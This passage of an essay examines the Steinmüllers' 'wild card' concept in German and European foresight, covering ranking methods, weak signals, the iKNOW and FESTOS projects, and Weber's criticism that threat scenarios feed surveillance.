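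The third scenario resembles later events, though it was not accurate as a prediction for 2015. The financial crash came in 2008, and the euro survived. Governments at first responded to the crash by coordinating their policies. The large populist victories came in 2016, with the British vote to leave the EU and Trump's first election. Supply chains broke down on a large scale only with the pandemic. By 2011 Steinmüller had a wild card called *Ende der Globalisierung* ("end of globalisation") that presented nearly the same populist scenario as a single event, in which the world's regions shut themselves off during a global crisis and a new cold war begins.

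The researchers relied on judgement to decide whether a shock "topples" a scenario. CAP's summary gives no rule for this, and another group might have decided that the sustainable society would absorb a crash through reform. The researchers found a believable path from a crash to populism, but this does not show that a crash makes populism likely.

Planners can also use wild cards to find out who would suffer from a shock. In *The 'Wild Cards' of European futures*, Smith and Dubois (2010) describe their use alongside scenarios for the development of Europe's regions. The wild cards were meant to bring in themes that the main scenarios had left out and to show how outside events might affect some parts of the continent more than others, differences that a European average would hide.

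### Before and after the event

The idea that a wild card has a "life cycle" fits the Steinmüllers' view that hidden pressures build up beforehand and a frame of reference settles again afterwards. Their introduction gives the flood of August 2002 as an example. The media were quick to call it the "flood of the century", but the Steinmüllers thought it might be an omen of similar disasters. They also thought it had made the wider public see climate change as a real challenge for the first time.

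The Steinmüllers were right to be suspicious of the media's "once-in-a-century" label, because people who have just been through such an event may feel safe for the next hundred years. The Elbe flooded badly again in 2013. By 2021 nobody could call a flood unimaginable, and that July forecasters warned of extreme rain days in advance. But the warnings did not lead to the necessary action, and the floods in western Germany killed more than 180 people.

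The Steinmüllers' advice on management starts with being ready for wild cards without denying them or panicking. Their example of a breakthrough in fuel cells suggests how a company might begin. They ask which firms would seize the opportunity first, which would drive others out of the market, and how the market's structure would change. These questions apply to lucky surprises as much as to disasters. Text messaging, for example, had brought mobile phone companies unexpected profits, and they were searching hard for the next such success, though the Steinmüllers doubted that anyone could plan one.

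Karlheinz Steinmüller later argued, according to *Preparing for the Unpredictable*, that policymakers will take wild cards seriously only if they get the chance to "play" with an irregular future. He also wants them to pay much more attention to wild cards than to trends. The advice about play is more convincing. A minister who has spent an afternoon deciding what to close during an imaginary blackout will probably remember more of it than of a report. But trends such as ageing determine most of what a pension office or a school authority has to do, and a planner who neglected them would fail even if no wild card occurred. *Wild Cards in Podcasts* reports that he argued in an April 2026 podcast that extreme scenarios were no longer optional and that companies and public authorities needed them to build effective strategies.

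### Nobody can prepare for everything

Hauptman and Steinmüller themselves raise the objection that a creative team can invent wild cards much faster than an organisation can prepare for them. Resources are limited, and even if some wild card is almost certain to occur, nobody knows which. They admit there is "no easy definite answer", but suggest ranking the wild cards and watching for weak signals.

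For the ranking they turn to John Petersen's Arlington Impact Index. Experts give each wild card a value on seven factors:

- **Timing:** whether the event would come in the near, medium or far future.
- **Reach:** whether its effects would be local, regional, national or global.
- **Vulnerability:** how exposed the people or systems concerned are.
- **Certainty of outcome:** how well anyone can tell what would follow. Greater uncertainty counts as greater impact.
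- **Opposition:** whether people would strongly resist the results, strongly support them, or something in between.
- **Rate of change:** whether the consequences would unfold over days, months, years or decades.
- **Power:** how close the change would come to the core of a person's life.

The index's seven factors do not include probability. This is consistent with the view that nobody can calculate the odds of a wild card, but it means that an asteroid impact will rank near the top however rare it is. A planner can use the index to identify which events would matter most, but still has to decide how much money to spend on each.

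The ranking also depends on how the planner combines the scores. If experts score events from 1 to 5, a slow global change might get 5 for reach and 1 for rate of change, and a somewhat faster regional one 3 and 2. The global change ranks higher if the planner adds the scores (6 to 5), but the regional one ranks higher if the planner multiplies them (6 to 5). Hauptman and Steinmüller accept that the index is "not written in stone". Experts in RACE2050, a European transport project, instead rated wild cards by likelihood, breadth of effect, impact on different parts of the industry and importance for decision makers. Any such ranking is best treated as a way to get experts to explain why they disagree.

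A planner can avoid part of the problem by choosing measures that help in many cases. The foresight website Shaping Tomorrow recommends listing possible surprises, selecting the most important, monitoring them and drawing up contingency plans. According to the site, the aim is to make an organisation better able to withstand or exploit similar shocks, and simple changes often bring enough side benefits to justify the effort. Its example is an early peak in oil supplies, which might lead a company to use less oil and find other sources. The same measures would help if war in the Middle East sharply raised the oil price, which is another of the Steinmüllers' examples.

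Side benefits also reduce the need to know the odds. Suppose that a precaution costs €10 million and would prevent a loss of €1 billion. Without other benefits, it pays only if the chance of the event is above 1 per cent. If it also saves €8 million in ordinary times, its net cost is €2 million, and it pays if the chance is above 0.2 per cent. People who cannot say whether the odds against the event are ten to one or a hundred to one can still be fairly confident that the chance is above 0.2 per cent.

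Planners are supposed to use weak signals to notice when a particular wild card is becoming more likely. Hauptman and Steinmüller recommend looking for them in opinions outside the consensus, which the organisers of Delphi surveys often set aside on purpose. But the signals still have to be interpreted. Their example is a trilogy by the science fiction writer Nancy Kress about people who do not need sleep, a theme close to the catalogue's "Sleeping is out". One reader might take the novels as a satire on the trend towards shorter nights, another as a hint about human evolution, and a third as a criticism of mental overload. Anyone who looks for signs of the future in fiction will find some, but those signs may mainly reflect the reader's own prejudices.

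The Steinmüllers' 2004 theory adds to the difficulty. If early signs make sense only after the frame of reference has changed, people watching for them cannot understand them at the time when watching would help. Signals should therefore be most useful for changes people already partly understand, such as a new infectious disease, and least useful for true futurequakes.

False alarms are a further problem, because wild cards are rare. Suppose an event has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year, and a certain signal appears in 80 per cent of the years with the event and 10 per cent of the years without it. When the signal appears, the chance of the event is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7.5 per cent, so more than nine alarms in ten would be false. Still, the event is then over seven times as likely as in an average year, which may justify checking the emergency supplies, though not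 evacuating a city.

iKNOW was a European research project on wild cards. In its project description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the applicants called the methods for detecting wild cards and weak signals "woefully underdeveloped" and complained that most futurists used wild cards to wake up their audiences and then did not follow through. In 2018, Hauptman and Steinmüller still saw a need for advances.

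Some researchers therefore plan for cases where the signals fail. In *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation*, Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues (2004) propose a management system that combines attention to weak signals with the ability to improvise. An organisation can practise improvisation on any entry in the catalogue, including those that will never happen. Staff who have rehearsed a blackout will know who may take decisions when the usual channels are down, which they would also need to know in a flood or an epidemic.

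## How the concept spread in German foresight and policy, and the criticism it met

German companies, federal institutions and European research projects use the concept of wild cards, but it is often hard to tell whether they got it from the Steinmüllers. A citation of the couple is good evidence of their influence. If Karlheinz Steinmüller took part in a project, the clients wanted his help but may not have adopted his theory. An organisation that simply uses the term may have taken it from the 1992 report, John Petersen or a later English-language source.

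### Evonik, the federal agencies and the security academy

The clearest credit to the Steinmüllers comes from industry. In *To Think Impossible Things*, written during the war in Ukraine, Björn Theis explains that Creavis, the innovation unit of the chemicals company Evonik, used wild cards to look for extreme risks. Theis, who is head of foresight at Creavis, credits Petersen with the first full description of the method and the Steinmüllers with refining it in Germany. His team built on both. With Evonik's controlling department, it identified 95 wild cards to add unlikely but extreme events to the company's picture of its risks. Creavis also planned to publish one wild card every Friday and ask readers on LinkedIn how it would affect their country, their work and their private lives.

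Theis repeats the Steinmüllers' argument that some wild card is almost bound to happen in the long run. Whether that is true depends on how unlikely each one is. He also credits Karlheinz Steinmüller with the argument that studying wild cards becomes more important as the world becomes more interconnected, because a single wild card then affects a larger area. This is plausible for a virus or a banking crisis, but connections also spread help, as when a country whose harvest fails imports grain.

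Theis has a professional connection to Karlheinz Steinmüller, who co-edited a 2018 volume that includes a chapter Theis co-wrote. Theis also doesn't name any decision that Evonik made differently because of the 95 wild cards. His account is good evidence that a large company adopted the method, but weak evidence that the method helped. He also narrows the concept by calling wild cards a process for exploring "future extreme risks", whereas the Steinmüllers included events that many people would welcome.

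Federal ministries and agencies seem to have rarely cited the wild card books. German writers on strategic foresight do cite the 2004 edition, for example for the point that connections look obvious only afterwards. The federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) opened its 2016 volume *Strategische Vorausschau in der Politikberatung* with a chapter by Karlheinz Steinmüller and Maria Schnurr on successful government foresight with qualitative scenarios. This shows that the agency valued his advice on scenarios, a much older and more widely used method than wild cards.

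The Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS) uses the term "wild card" without naming the Steinmüllers. According to its 2022 brochure *Methodenseminar Strategische Vorausschau*, the academy offers its foresight seminar twice a year, in three two-day modules, mainly to senior officials of federal and state authorities. They learn about wild cards in the first module, along with scenarios and trend analysis. The federal government had said it wanted to make the academy a national centre for foresight, so the seminar is probably the most direct way the concept reaches German officials.

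By 2025 BAKS could use the term in passing. Its newsletter *Kompetenzzentrum Strategische Vorausschau Ausgabe 1/2025* (2025) opens by remarking that one could argue at length about whether several wild cards or continuing trends had caused the year's turbulent start. Elina Hiltunen had raised much the same doubt about the whole concept in 2006.

The term "wild card" now competes with many others. In *Foresight-Phänomene*, Bollien (2023) gives a personal survey of the field's animal metaphors from inside the academy's foresight centre. He notes that black swans are somewhat similar to wild cards, then discusses the "grey rhino", a likely and visible threat that people neglect, and the "black elephant", a large danger that everyone knows about and nobody wants to address. He describes the COVID-19 pandemic as a known danger that people ignored, as a black elephant, and as a "green swan", a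 term from the Bank for International Settlements for events that are certain to happen at an unknown time. Choosing among these labels does little to help an official prepare for the next pandemic. They are more useful for explaining why earlier warnings failed, because someone who never heard of a danger needs different help from someone who knew about it and ignored it.

### iKNOW and the limits of expert ratings

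The European Union paid for a much larger trial of the concept, the research project iKNOW, which ran from 2008 to 2011. Hauptman and Steinmüller think it was probably the first publicly funded international project devoted entirely to wild cards and weak signals. They present it as a model but do not say what part Steinmüller himself had in it, so the project is better evidence of the concept's standing in European research than of the books' influence.

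According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for iKNOW, the team went through more than 3,000 EU-funded research projects for signs of change that policymakers had missed. Its members also read news, journals, blogs and science fiction, and volunteers sent in ideas. The team collected more than 1,000 wild cards and weak signals, then chose 60 of each to describe in detail and put to experts in an online survey.

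For each wild card, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how much priority policymakers should give it within ten years and later. They rated its importance for science and innovation policy and its likely impact on eight areas, including infrastructure, the economy, security and ecosystems. They then judged how well prepared decision makers were and picked research strategies that might help.

The experts rated policymakers' preparedness as very low, and in many cases as non-existent, even for wild cards they rated as very important. Hauptman and Steinmüller conclude that policymakers need to become more aware of wild cards.

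Ratings like these can show what informed people believe, where they agree, and which events they think deserve a closer look. But a low score for preparedness is only an opinion. To find out whether a ministry was prepared, someone would have to check whether it had a plan, a budget, supplies and staff who had practised. A gap in preparedness was also likely because the team was looking for issues that had stayed off the "policy radar", and policymakers will seldom have prepared for something they have not noticed.

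A gap between importance and preparedness may be reasonable. Suppose one event would cost €100 billion and has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring, while another would cost €5 billion and has a 10 per cent chance. The expected losses are €100 million and €500 million. Experts who think only of the damage will rate the first event as more important, but a government with a limited budget may do better to prepare for the second. One of the 60 wild cards was an invisibility spray sold in ordinary shops, which few taxpayers would expect their government to plan for.

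In the Finnish part of the survey, *iKnow Delphi 2.0 / National Survey*, Myllylä, Sajeva and colleagues (2011) evaluated ten wild cards on food and energy by importance and preparedness, and also by likelihood in different periods. Five concerned algae, including one in which algae fuel replaced oil by 2030 and another in which it made Australia the world's biggest energy producer. Algae fuel attracted a lot of money and hope around 2010, much of which has since gone. The list supports the suspicion that people who try to imagine surprises borrow heavily from what excites people at the time.

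Hauptman and Steinmüller report that wild cards and weak signals taken from science fiction novels differed little in quality from those taken from other sources. They mean this as a point in favour of the novels, but it could equally count against the other sources, and they do not say how quality was measured.

Many of iKNOW's wild cards were positive. The final report gives Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin as a past example. The team's 44 "policy alerts" for decision makers (45 titles, two of which share a number) include "Empowerment of women" and "Free time society in Europe" as well as "Killer Virus".

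In Germany, *Die Zeit* and the *Financial Times Deutschland* wrote about the project. Britain's Centre for Workforce Intelligence commissioned a version of the system for planning the health workforce. Otherwise, CORDIS measures the project's success largely by its 1,700 community members, nearly 143,000 page views, academic references and briefings. These figures don't measure whether the gap in preparedness narrowed.

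### Threats as short stories

FESTOS, another EU project, aimed to find dangers that people had not considered when they used new technology, including dangers from terrorism and organised crime, according to nexus Institut's *Foresight of Evolving Security Threats Posed by Emerging Technologies*. The team invited Karlheinz Steinmüller to write four scenarios as short science fiction stories set around 2030.

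The team scanned about 80 emerging technologies for possible misuse, then surveyed experts on a selection of them. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for FESTOS, the team aimed the survey at about 2,000 experts chosen by the project partners, and 288 took part. People who already worried about the misuse of technology were probably the most likely to answer. The experts rated the likelihood and severity of each possible misuse. The team treated threats rated unlikely but severe as possible wild cards and as material for the stories.

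Hauptman and Steinmüller trace the story "At the Flea Market" to a workshop where someone mentioned that criminals might sell certain advanced products on the black market. The team later turned the black market into a flea market, where people buy old-fashioned goods that still work after the newer ones have failed. The writer then had to decide who these people were, how they earned a living, and what they wanted. An abstract scenario can leave such questions open, but a story fails if it does, so its writer has to think about daily life.

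A good story can also make an unlikely danger feel close. Readers remember the frightened characters better than the low probability, which is not part of the plot. The most serious German-language criticism of wild cards follows directly from this use of stories.

### Weber's argument

Weber (2014) opens *Wild Cards. Imagination als Katastrophenprävention* with a FESTOS story in which a swarm of artificial insects attacks an eleven-year-old girl on an organic farm. Weber finds it more than bizarre that publicly funded security researchers should produce such a story, and asks why they do.

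Weber begins her answer with the Cold War, when nobody had experience of nuclear war or could repeat one as an experiment. Herman Kahn and other American strategists therefore gave up the usual scientific standards and used imagined scenarios in place of evidence. Weber grants that this at least opened the monstrosities of nuclear deterrence to discussion. But Kahn and his colleagues faced one fairly definite threat from one known opponent, while today's security planners deal with many vague and changing dangers, such as terrorism, failed states, floods and interrupted supplies.

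Planners in this position turn to what Weber, following the sociologist Lee Clarke, calls "possibilistic" risk management, which focuses more on what could happen than on how likely it is. After the attacks of September 11, the American commission of inquiry demanded that the authorities use imagination routinely. The search never ends because another danger is always possible, and each one that researchers find makes people more aware of risk and creates demand for more research. She argues that wild cards thereby feed the sense of threat.

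Fear then leads to surveillance. The more dangers people see, and the more boundless these seem, the more reasonable the most sweeping precautions sound. The authorities mostly add cameras, databases and biometric checks, which Weber finds surprisingly unimaginative, and suspicion begins to count for more than evidence. Her examples of such measures include the retention of telephone and internet data and a New York police system that combined the pictures from 3,000 cameras with number-plate scanners and emergency calls.

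Meanwhile, the political, social and economic causes of terrorism, organised crime and migration receive little attention, and technology appears to be the only remedy. It can also create new dangers, as when more money for security research leads to more laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Weber compares the process to the Cold War, when strategists who speculated about future terrors helped speed up the arms race. She concludes that stories about insect swarms may "possibly" fuel a similar build-up in civil security.

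### The books and their use in security research

Weber mentions the 2004 book only in passing, and her definition of wild cards as unlikely events with fatal effects does not fit it. The Steinmüllers also include welcome events, such as the peaceful revolution in East Germany and a cheap drug against AIDS. The list of innovations in *Content Wild-Cards* (Steinmüller and Steinmüller, 2004) begins with "Infinite Energy". On their website, they write that trends "close" the future while wild cards open up new futures. Much of this would be useless for frightening the public into accepting more cameras.

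The Steinmüllers also anticipated part of her criticism. In their account of the millennium bug, they warn that fear of the uncertain can make people overreact. And much of their catalogue concerns values, consumption, population and politics, where a camera would be little help.

The book is partly responsible for the view of wild cards as threats. The Steinmüllers call a wild card a "mostly unwelcome" surprise, and their introduction describes wild cards as lurking behind planners' backs and torpedoing the most stable trends. This language probably helped sell the book to managers, and it makes the hopeful examples easy to forget. Theis, for example, credits the Steinmüllers but presents wild cards only as extreme risks.

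FESTOS comes much closer to what Weber describes, and is very nearly the endless search for threats she has in mind. Its final report calls the 33 examples it examined the tip of the iceberg and suggests that a deeper search might reveal "more and more" of them. When the survey found that even experts were insufficiently aware of such threats, the team took this as proof of how important FESTOS was, but it could have said the same if the experts had already been worried. Weber does not, however, measure public fear before and after such projects.

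Weber's charge about surveillance fits FESTOS less well. The experts the team consulted favoured "soft" measures such as codes of conduct and internal rules at research centres, and the team debated at length how to protect the freedom of science. The team also proposed principles for controlling sensitive knowledge and discussed national and European bodies that would watch for emerging threats. These measures would extend security thinking further into research, but more through committees than through surveillance technology. The surveillance systems Weber lists did not originate in wild card exercises. By her own account, the trend towards managing risk through surveillance began in the 1990s at the latest, and Germany's security research programme relied on scenarios but not primarily on wild cards.

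Authorities can also imagine a disaster in detail and then take too few precautions rather than too many. A risk analysis that the German government sent to parliament in January 2013 described a pandemic caused by an invented SARS-like virus, with millions of deaths. When a real coronavirus arrived seven years later, German hospitals and surgeries were short of masks.

Weber's best-supported complaint is that planners neglect social causes. The FESTOS researchers started from technologies and asked how criminals or terrorists might misuse them. They considered the social climate in which threats might arise and which parts of society those threats would harm. But their task largely excluded why anyone would want to commit such attacks and what might make fewer people want to. With the same budget, researchers could have written four stories about how a young man drifts into a violent group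 and who might have stopped him.

Hauptman and Steinmüller also warn that imagination can "betray you" by bringing in hidden value judgements and prejudices. They advise writers to be careful with metaphors and adjectives, and recommend that a small editorial team or experts from earlier in the process review each story. The FESTOS team dropped the title "To Dust and Ashes" for its flea market story because it seemed overwrought, and the writer tried not to disparage the new products.

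This is good advice for editing a story, but the most important value judgement in FESTOS came before the stories were written. The project belonged to the EU's security research programme, and its task was to find threats. Even with every loaded adjective removed, its four stories would still be about attacks. Weber's argument therefore applies much more to this use of wild cards than to the Steinmüllers' books, and reviewers who wanted to answer it would have to examine a project's research question as well as the wording of its stories.
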